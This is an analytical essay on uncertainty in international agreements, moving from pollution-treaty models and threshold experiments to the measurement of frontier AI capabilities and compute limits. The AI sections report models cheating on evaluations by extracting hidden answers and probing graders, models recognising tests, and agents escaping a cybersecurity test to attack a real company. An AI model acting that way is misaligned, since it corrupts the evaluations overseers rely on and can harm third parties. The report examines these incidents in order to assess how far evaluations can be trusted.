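In 1989 the political scientist Oran Young argued that doubt can help governments to agree. A government that cannot tell how a rule will affect it has a reason to prefer one that is fair to everyone. Young called this a "veil of uncertainty", a term from the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan. On this view, waiting for better science may make agreement harder, because each government will then know exactly what it stands to lose.

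Seong-lin Na and Hyun Song Shin turned the idea into a mathematical model in 1998. In the model, three countries start out identical but later turn out to gain different amounts from pollution cuts. The countries did better on average if they negotiated before learning who would gain most than if they negotiated afterwards.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Three countries can each make a cut that costs 13 and brings the three of them benefits worth 15 in total. Before they know how the benefits will be divided, each expects to receive 5 from every cut, so if all three cut, each expects to gain 3 × 5 − 13 = 2. No country gains by leaving, because the other two would then each expect only 10 for a cost of 13 and would give up as well.

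Suppose instead that the countries first learn that their shares will be 3, 5 and 7. If all three cut, the first country would lose 4, the second would gain 2 and the third would gain 8, so the first refuses to join. Without it, the second would get a benefit of only 10 at a cost of 13, so it refuses too. The third would then bear the same cost for a benefit of 7, so it also refuses. Learning the shares first has prevented an agreement that would have gained the three countries 6 in total.

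The third country could save the agreement by paying 5 to the first. The first would then gain 1, the second 2 and the third 3. Michael Finus and Pedro Pintassilgo studied such payments in 2012, when they extended Na and Shin's analysis to any number of countries and to doubt about the cost of cuts. They proposed a system of payments between members that reduces the harm from learning and can even make learning beneficial.

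Na and Shin's result therefore applies best where countries are similar before the doubt is resolved and cannot compensate one another, and neither condition is common. Norway knew that it was downwind of Britain long before anyone calculated the source-receptor matrix, and governments agreed to unequal sulphur ceilings in 1994 even though they could by then see from the matrix who gained. Doubt can also be one-sided. If coal producers know what a limit will cost them while their neighbours are unsure of the benefit, the doubt affects only the countries that might have pressed for an agreement.

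### When nobody knows how serious the harm is

Governments may instead all be unsure how much each cut would benefit them as a group. Economists study this with models of self-enforcing agreements, in which no court can force a country to join or stay. An agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

Suppose there are ten identical countries. A cut costs the country that makes it 10 and is worth *b* to each of the ten. If *b* is less than 10, no country will make a cut on its own. A group of *n* countries gains from cutting together only if *n* × *b* is at least 10, and the stable group is the smallest one that meets this condition. If a member leaves that group, the others stop cutting, and the member that left is worse off. In a larger group, a member could leave, save its 10 and still benefit from the others' cuts.

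The stable group has only two members if the harm is grave and *b* is 6, but eight if the harm is mild and *b* is 1.4. If the countries think the two cases are equally likely and expect to learn nothing more, they will act on the average benefit of 3.7 and form a group of three.

In 2007, Charles Kolstad used a model of this kind in which countries are identical and share the same uncertainty about the benefit of cuts. He found that uncertainty by itself made the agreement smaller, and that learning could make it larger or smaller, depending on the costs and benefits. In 2008, he and Alistair Ulph compared countries that never learn the benefit with countries that learn it before joining and countries that learn it after joining but before deciding whether to cut. They found that learning generally reduced the total gain.

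The invented numbers give the same ranking.

| When the countries learn *b* | Members of the stable group | Expected total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 | 81 |
| Before joining | 2 if the harm is grave, 8 if it is mild | 66 |
| After joining, before cutting | 2, which cut only if the harm is grave | 50 |

Without learning, each cut is worth an expected 37 to the ten countries and costs 10, so three cuts bring a gain of 3 × 27 = 81. If the countries learn how grave the harm is before joining, two cuts bring a gain of 100 when it is grave and eight cuts bring a gain of 32 when it is mild, for an average of 66. Learning raises the average membership from three to five but lowers the average gain, because the large group forms only when cuts are worth least, so the number of countries that join is a poor guide to what an agreement achieves.

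These results depend heavily on assuming that every cut costs the same. In the models of Finus and Pintassilgo, each further unit of reduction costs more than the last. If countries are identical and the benefit per unit is constant, the stable group has three members whether the harm is grave or mild. Learning cannot change who joins, but it lets countries cut more when cuts are worth more. With the same two values of *b*, learning would raise the expected total payoff by about 39%. Finus and Pintassilgo find that learning the overall size of the benefit helps, but learning how it is divided can hurt.

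Neither kind of model supports a general rule that governments should agree before the science improves. Both also leave out much of what keeps countries in real treaties. In the models, a country that stays out faces no penalty and loses no trade, whereas the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined.

### A danger threshold that players could not see

Harm from pollution may stay small up to some threshold and then become catastrophic. The economist Barrett has argued that if countries know where the threshold is, and the loss from crossing it is large enough, fear of crossing it can keep them to an agreement without any other penalty. Each country would make its share of the cuts as long as it expected the others to do so.

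Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested what happens when players are unsure of the threshold. They recruited 500 students at the University of Magdeburg and divided them into 50 groups of ten. Each student received €11 to spend on chips, which stood for cuts in emissions. Ten chips cost €0.10 each and another ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every member lost €15. Each student also received €20 that could not be spent on chips, so that nobody would end up owing money.

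The players first proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, though neither was binding. They then all contributed once, at the same time. In one treatment they knew that the threshold was 150 chips. In the other four, the computer drew it afterwards from a range centred on 150, with every value equally likely. Each player finished with €32.50 if everyone contributed 15 chips and the threshold was 150, compared with €16 if nobody contributed any.

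The theory predicts that behaviour changes sharply when the range reaches a certain width. Suppose the group has pledged enough chips to be safe, and one player considers buying one expensive chip fewer. The player would save €1 but give up the €0.05 the chip would have returned, for a net saving of €0.95. If the range is *w* chips wide, the missing chip raises the risk of losing €15 by 1/*w*. Buying the chip is in the player's own interest only if 15/*w* is at least 0.95, so *w* can be at most about 15.8. The missing chip costs the player €1.50 on average with a range of 145 to 155, which is enough to deter cheating, but only €0.75 with a range of 140 to 160, which is less than the player saves.

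The results fit this prediction closely.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Remaining groups | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | Suffered the loss | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | At least a 30% chance of avoiding it | 80% |
| 140–160 | None | Suffered the loss | 55% |
| 135–165 | None | Suffered the loss | 46% |
| 100–200 | None | One reduced its risk by 7%; the others suffered the loss | 18% |

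Even with the widest range, the ten players together would have gained from buying enough chips to be safe. Each extra chip reduced their combined expected loss by €1.50 and cost them a net €0.50, after the €0.05 it returned to each player. They failed because each player's own incentive differed from the group's. Barrett and Dannenberg also cite earlier research in which doubt about the size of the loss made no difference to cooperation. Uncertainty about where danger begins may therefore harm an agreement more than uncertainty about how bad the danger is.

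The critical width of 15.8 chips depended on the prices and the €15 loss, so the experiment does not show that negotiators need to know a threshold to within any particular percentage. If the loss had been €150, the same calculation would have given a critical width of about 158 chips, and even the range from 100 to 200 should have supported cooperation. A large enough catastrophe could deter countries from cheating even if scientists knew its threshold only roughly.

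### Can better information arrive too late?

The Magdeburg players made only one decision and knew from the start how uncertain their threshold was, whereas governments decide repeatedly while research continues. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) studied repeated decisions in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, using a ten-round game with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. Each of the four treatments had ten groups of six. Each player had $40 and could contribute $0, $2 or $4 in each round. If a group's total was below the threshold at the end, its members lost 90% of the money they had left.

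Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. In the sixth round, a third of these uncertain groups unexpectedly learned that the threshold was between $84 and $156, and another third learned that it was between $108 and $132.

| Information about the threshold | Average group contribution | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
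| Known from the start | $119.00 | 90% |
| Wide range throughout | $101.40 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 | $109.40 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 | $124.20 | 61% |

Groups that received the most precise information contributed significantly more in the second half of the game than groups that stayed uncertain. Their chance of success was also higher, at 61% compared with 42%, but this difference was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only ten groups in each treatment. The less precise information had no significant effect on either measure. Groups that received it had a 38% chance of success, but this doesn't mean they contributed less than the uncertain groups, because a total of $101.40 gives a 42% chance under the widest range but only a 24% chance when the range is $84 to $156.

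Better information did not make the groups cautious either. With the narrowest range, a total of $132, or $22 a player, would have ruled out disaster, but only two of the ten groups reached it. Most aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, which left an even chance of disaster. If scientists gave negotiators a best estimate and an error range, the negotiators might likewise set the limit at the best estimate.

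The uncertain groups nevertheless contributed $101, far more than the roughly $11 the theory predicted if everyone followed their own interest. Hurlstone and colleagues note that an earlier ten-round experiment produced a similar success rate of about 42%, and that uncertainty seems to do less damage in repeated games than in single ones. In a repeated game, players can see whether the others are keeping their promises and adjust. Hurlstone and colleagues urge caution, however, because the experiments differed in other ways too.

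Hurlstone and colleagues also describe an experiment by Milinski and others that is relevant to whether to set a provisional number. All groups had to reach a final threshold, and some also had to reach an intermediate one halfway through. The intermediate threshold modestly raised their chance of reaching the final one. This suggests that an early target can help people coordinate, but the players had no doubt about either number.

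### What the games leave out

The players in Magdeburg and Western Australia faced a threshold that certainly existed, and they agreed on the odds because the experimenters announced them, whereas governments argue about whether there is a threshold at all. The players were also equally rich and equally exposed to the loss, unlike countries. Nobody represented an industry or had to win an election, and the largest sums at stake were a few dozen euros or dollars. The students could make pledges but could not conclude a binding treaty, so the games are better evidence of what happens without enforcement than of what a treaty could add.

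Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the threshold is too uncertain to deter cheating, countries need to create a deterrent themselves, as the Montreal Protocol did with its trade restrictions. Their game can be used to calculate how large the deterrent must be. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, a player who withholds one expensive chip saves €0.95 and increases the expected loss from catastrophe by only €0.15. A fine of €0.80 would cancel the net gain if it were certain to be imposed.

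The calculation assumes that everyone can see who fell short. The experimenters counted the chips without error, and the coalition models also assume that countries know who has made the promised cuts. The experiments and models therefore deal mainly with doubt about harm and leave out doubt about compliance, which caused most of the trouble under the test ban.

Suppose inspectors detect 90% of players who withhold a chip but also wrongly accuse 10% of those who buy every chip they promised. Withholding a chip then raises the chance of a fine by only 80 percentage points, so the fine must be €1 instead of €0.80 to deter it. If inspectors detect 60% and wrongly accuse 40%, the difference is 20 points and the fine must be €4. An honest player would then pay €1.60 in fines on average, which is more than the price of the chip and a good reason to stay out of the agreement. If honest players are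 as likely to be accused as cheats, no fine will deter cheating. More research on where the threshold lies would not reduce false accusations.

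## How well can the capabilities and risks of frontier AI be measured?

A fine can deter a government from breaking a treaty only if inspectors can usually tell a violation from compliance. If a treaty limited what frontier AI models can do, inspectors would depend on capability evaluations, which score models on a set of tasks. These evaluations rank models fairly consistently, but they are much less reliable for measuring how capable a particular model is, and still less reliable for predicting how much harm it might cause.

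### How testers produce a score

The best-known measure of AI capability is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit in California, proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The model itself may finish in minutes, because the two hours describe the difficulty of the task.

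METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The testers start with more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a computer can score. They pay professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and use the average time of the successful attempts as the length of each of those tasks. They connect the model to an evaluation harness, which is the software, tools and rules through which it works. They use a small separate set of tasks to choose a suitable harness and fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. This is part of elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance. The model then attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.

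Finally, the testers fit a curve to the results. In simplified form, the probability that the model completes a task of length *t* is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an invented model has a 50% horizon of four hours and *k* is 1. The same curve gives it an 80% horizon of one hour and a 99% horizon of about two and a half minutes. All three numbers describe the same model, so a treaty would have to specify the success rate.

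Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success standard "does not address reliable performance". METR also publishes 80% time horizons, but explains that a 99% horizon would require many more short tasks and that a few broken tasks could distort it.

### Too few long tasks, and some faulty ones

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that METR, where she works, had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and had more often guessed than measured how long the very long ones take people. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of where it would start to fail. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David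 Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimated rate of progress. When it announced an enlarged set of tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) reported that its estimate of the horizon's doubling time since 2024 had fallen from 109 days to 89. The horizon would grow about tenfold in a year at the old rate and about seventeenfold at the new one. METR thought the new tasks probably differed slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

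Some test items are faulty. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems, and a computer checks whether a model's solution works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. In at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems (16% of the whole test), the checks rejected correct solutions. If the checks rejected every correct solution to those problems, a perfect programmer could score only 84%. A model could score higher if it had memorised the expected answers, and OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Auditors have also found faulty items in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor.

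Mathematics tests have had the same trouble. In June 2026 the research institute Epoch AI published a new version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard problems, after finding errors in 42% of them. A wrong answer key biases the score in the same way every time the test is run, so someone has to check the problems and their answers instead of repeating the test.

### One model, two harnesses

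ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal, and scores more by using fewer moves. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter.

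The harnesses differ in what the model retains from one turn to the next. With the Standard harness, it retains only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter, it also retains its hidden reasoning, and the software condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work. ARC Prize ran each harness at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
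|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's effort setting hardly affects its score with the Provider Adapter, but changes it by 45 points with the Standard harness, where the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. Reports that Astra "scored 35%" and that it "scored 99.9%" could therefore both be accurate.

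ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions and the Provider Adapter to find out what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing two companies' models, but the Provider Adapter result is probably more relevant to a treaty about AI's dangers, because people who misuse a model will use whatever features they can get.

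Scores from different harnesses are easy to mix up. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertised the 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet, like many others, had compared this figure with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. That comparison makes Astra's score almost 13 times Sol's, whereas on the Standard harness it was eight times Sol's. The same restriction had also lowered Sol's score. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued that the official harness understated what the model could do. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra later confirmed that these features can make a very large difference.

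A model may also do better because testers let it work for longer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found this in simulated attacks on computer networks. Raising the amount of text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of words) improved its performance by up to 59%. A test score is therefore closer to a lower bound on what a model can do than to a best estimate. Someone else may get better results with a better prompt, better tools or a bigger budget, and a developer that wants to stay below a legal limit has little reason to try them.

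### What counts as success?

In June, METR (2026) published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon from the same set of runs, because the result depended on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out how METR would test the final one.

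| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

Counting a run as a success when the model steals the answer overstates its ability, because the model has not shown that it can do the task. Counting the run as a failure may understate its ability, since the model might have completed the task honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Discarding the run avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the numbers from these three rules robust. It also says that the wording of the instructions probably affects how often a model cheats, so an error in the harness can cause an error in scoring.

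American estimates of Soviet nuclear tests had a factor-of-two error, so the top of the 95% range was four times the bottom. For Sol, the top is eight times the bottom under METR's usual rule alone. The choice of rule also changes the estimate by a factor of at least 24. If a treaty had set the limit at 50 hours, Sol would have been below it under the usual rule and above it under the other two.

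METR still judged, based on other test scores and the long-term trend, that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had supplied those scores, and its lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

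### Do the scores carry over to real work?

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, unlike most real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that none involves dealing with other agents and that mistakes are penalized in very few. He also thinks the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. METR acknowledges much of the criticism of its tasks. Its follow-up research found that models perform substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole instead of by automatic checks alone.

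AI companies have begun to publish results from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate for tasks of four to eight hours was 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, so an average over all tasks would depend heavily on the mix of tasks.

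In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to calculate 80% time horizons for real work. The results were about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and nine minutes for Google. The horizons implied by benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long. Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to the task, and Naam notes that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. Even a full tenfold correction would leave benchmark horizons three to four times too long.

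In November 2026 METR published new results on much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Citing a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

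The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. METR also asked models to grade philosophical arguments, and the models did this less well than people. The same summary reports that the newest models rate "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models may therefore be improving at judgement too, from a lower starting point, but these ratings depend on the opinion of a few METR employees.

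These results matter for a treaty because governments worry about AI systems that could take over AI research, which includes choosing what to study. A time horizon on coding tasks is a proxy for the ability to do that research, and either could rise much faster than the other.

### From capability to harm

Even a perfect capability score would not measure risk, because risk also depends on how many people would misuse the model, what else they would need and what defences they would face. For an attack that takes several steps, the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, given success at the earlier ones.

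Suppose a group wants to make and release a pathogen. Without AI, it has a 90% chance of finding a workable design, a 2% chance of producing it and a 50% chance of releasing it effectively, so its overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.9%. An AI model that made the design certain would raise the overall chance only to 1%, while one that raised the chance of production from 2% to 20% would raise it to 9%. The first model might get full marks in a written biology exam and add almost nothing to the danger. Uncertainty also multiplies across the steps. If experts' estimates for production and for release each span a factor of ten, their estimates of the overall chance can span a factor of a hundred.

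Engineers have made calculations like this for nuclear reactors since the 1970s. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method is hard to transfer to AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that nobody listed. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but the paper finds no consensus on what that is. Bayesian networks, which the paper discusses, represent how each step depends on the others and let analysts update the probabilities as evidence arrives, but experts struggle to supply reliable probabilities for them.

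An experiment can replace some of this guesswork. A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, involved 153 people with little experience of laboratory biology. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Over the summer of 2025, both groups attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of building a virus.

In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others. Only about nine people completed it in all, so the difference could easily be chance. The researchers therefore also pooled the results of the individual tasks and estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be anywhere from reducing the chance of success by about a quarter to multiplying it by more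 than two and a half.

A government could cite the trial to argue that AI gives novices no significant help or that it might more than double their chance of success, and the data would be consistent with either claim. The trial is still better evidence than an exam because it measured what people managed to do in a laboratory. But it took time, and its participants used models from mid-2025. More capable models were already on sale when the results appeared.

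Testers can study cyberattacks more quickly, because a simulated network costs less than a laboratory and no one gets hurt. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete the whole attack, in three of ten attempts. But no one was defending the network, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so the Institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

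In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of it and attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that the agents' hacking skills can work outside a simulation, but not how likely they are to work against a particular target, which a numerical limit on risk would require.

### What the measurements are good enough for

Models rank in much the same order on different tests, at least when they are not close rivals. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports overall scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for Sol, but on software alone Fable leads Astra by 167 to 164.

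Differences this small depend on the choice of test. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon, so Astra's overall lead of two points over Fable corresponds to a horizon only about 1.3 times as long. Generations of models differ by much more. By Timothy Lee's figures, the time horizon grew 45-fold, from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 3 hours for GPT-5 in 2025. That increase is larger than even the 24-fold difference between METR's lowest and highest estimates for Sol.

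A ranking of models does not show how much they differ in capability. If one model scores 40% on a test and another 80%, the second is not necessarily twice as capable, because a single obstacle may have blocked the first model on many similar tasks. A government could use a ranking to require closer examination of any model that beats all earlier ones, but it would need other evidence to decide how much more dangerous that model is.

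Trends can also be more reliable than single readings, for the same reason that a 30% cut in sulphur could be measured with a biased inventory. Suppose METR's human times are all twice as long as they should be. A model with a true horizon of two hours will appear to have a horizon of four, and a later model with a true horizon of eight hours will appear to have one of 16. Both estimates are wrong, but the measured horizon doubles twice, as the true one does. The bias no longer cancels if the percentage error grows with the length of the task, and Naam argues that the gap between tests and real work is widening.

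Several organisations have found similar trends. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute calculated that METR's 80% time horizon was doubling about every 4.2 months, and it also found rapid growth in its own cyber tests. METR has found exponential growth in fields other than software, though at very different levels.

METR has also checked Anthropic's account of its own progress. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had reported that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and calculated 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The figures differ because METR included models that Anthropic had not released. METR used Anthropic's own index, which consists of easily checked tasks, so its result confirms Anthropic's calculation more than it confirms that the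 index is a good measure of progress. Allowing for other doubts, METR put the true figure between 1.3 and 3.

### Which problems would more work cure?

Random error is the easiest kind to reduce. Testers need more long tasks, more runs and more measurements of how long people take. Paying three experts to attempt each of 100 new 40-hour tasks would take 12,000 hours of work and cost $1.8 million at $150 an hour, which is little for a government. But if the longest task in a set takes 160 hours and the horizon is now 40 hours, the horizon will match that task after two more doublings, or about seven months at 3.6 months each. Testers would have to keep adding longer tasks while progress continued at that pace.

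Audits can remove faulty test items. Testers would disagree much less if they agreed on a harness, a budget and a rule for cheating, though each choice would still favour some models over others. They can also replace pass-or-fail scoring. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. In METR's first trial, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Careful checking showed that the apparent gains of two older models were noise, while two newer ones achieved real speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%. This kind of measure has no fixed ceiling, but it requires an estimate of what it would cost a person to achieve the same improvement. METR based that estimate largely on interviews with two people and an AI model's estimates.

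Negotiation, unlike further research, could solve the problem of secrecy. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the published report on its progress. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR admits readers must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Western governments similarly accepted Soviet calculations of cross-border sulphur that they could not reproduce. A treaty could give inspectors access to evidence that AI companies withhold, but the companies will resist if they think this would help their competitors.

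Other problems may persist however much testers spend. When experts disagree about what good work looks like, as with the choice of a research direction, adding graders will measure the disagreement more precisely but not resolve it. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that he expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. A failed test also cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, since a better harness might still bring it out. Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

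The probability of a catastrophe is the hardest quantity to validate. Researchers can time novices in a laboratory or count the steps of a simulated attack, but they cannot release pathogens to see how often an epidemic follows. Attackers will also change their methods as defences improve, so a probability that was accurate last year may be wrong now. Estimates of catastrophic risk will still depend partly on expert opinion, and governments that oppose a limit will be able to find experts who dispute the estimates behind it.

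## Can training compute stand in for capability in a treaty?

Because capability scores are easy to dispute, most drafters of AI treaties would limit training compute instead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has published one of the most detailed drafts, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper says it would be preferable to limit what models can do, but that nobody can confidently predict this before training. It calls compute "an available proxy".

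A developer has to plan its compute in advance, so governments can apply a limit before the model exists. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) gives further reasons why compute has served as a proxy for capability. Governments can quantify it, detect it and deny it to others, and only a few companies make the chips. CFC production had some of the same advantages for the Montreal Protocol. Compute was also informative about capability, because language models made fewer prediction errors, in a regular pattern, as developers trained them with more of it.

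### One training run, two estimates

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate training compute *C*. The first starts from the hardware:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*,

where *N* is the number of chips, *L* the time they run in seconds, *H* the peak number of operations each can perform per second, and *U* the fraction of that peak they achieve on average.

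The second starts from the model and its data:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* the number of training tokens. The 6 arises because the model uses about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameters should change.

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The second formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The company used 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, for 30 days. If it assumes the chips achieved 40% of their peak, the first formula gives 1.03 × 10^25. The estimates differ by only 14%, but a threshold in European law, 10^25, lies between them. If the chips really achieved 35%, the first formula also gives 9.0 × 10^24.

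The gap can be much larger. One of the Commission's own examples is a language model with a billion parameters whose developer reported 370,000 hours of H100 use. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and calculates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The second formula gives the same answer only if the developer used about 110 trillion tokens. The largest token count in the Commission's list is 36 trillion, which would give only a third of the hardware estimate. The chips may have run well below 50% utilisation, or the hours may include work that the formula leaves out. An inspector would need the developer's records to find out.

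The second formula also assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token, counting them all overstates the compute by a factor of 20. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, discusses the difficulty of estimating compute for complex designs and the need for standardised methods.

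The Commission lets companies choose how to estimate training compute if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A report of 9.0 × 10^24 could therefore mean a true total of 11.7 × 10^24. If the company is honest, this error is still much smaller than the factor of two in American estimates of Soviet nuclear tests.

### Thresholds in law and in draft treaties

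Under the European Union's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft and attack. The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the July 2026 amendments to the Act did not delay these duties.

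Exceeding the threshold is therefore allowed, but it triggers closer examination. A 2023 American executive order similarly used 10^26 FLOP as a trigger for reporting, until President Trump revoked it.

The idea of an international ceiling on training compute dates back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, states would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and any further training above 10^23 FLOP for models that existed before the agreement. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. States would also have to place any chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored facility.

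The cluster limit supports the compute cap by making it slow to break with one small unmonitored cluster. At 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to perform 10^22 operations and four years to perform 10^24.

Scher and colleagues set the cap below the compute of many existing models. They estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. They chose a low number because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four include a prohibition, at levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Compute can be counted well enough to enforce any of these limits, but that doesn't show which limit is safe.

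### What could inspectors check?

Verification is easiest at data centres that a state has declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, argues that inspections could start immediately if states gave inspectors access. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Koopmanschap and Barten add that inspectors could measure power use and network traffic and rerun parts of a declared training run to see whether the results match. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, they could have the power cut off.

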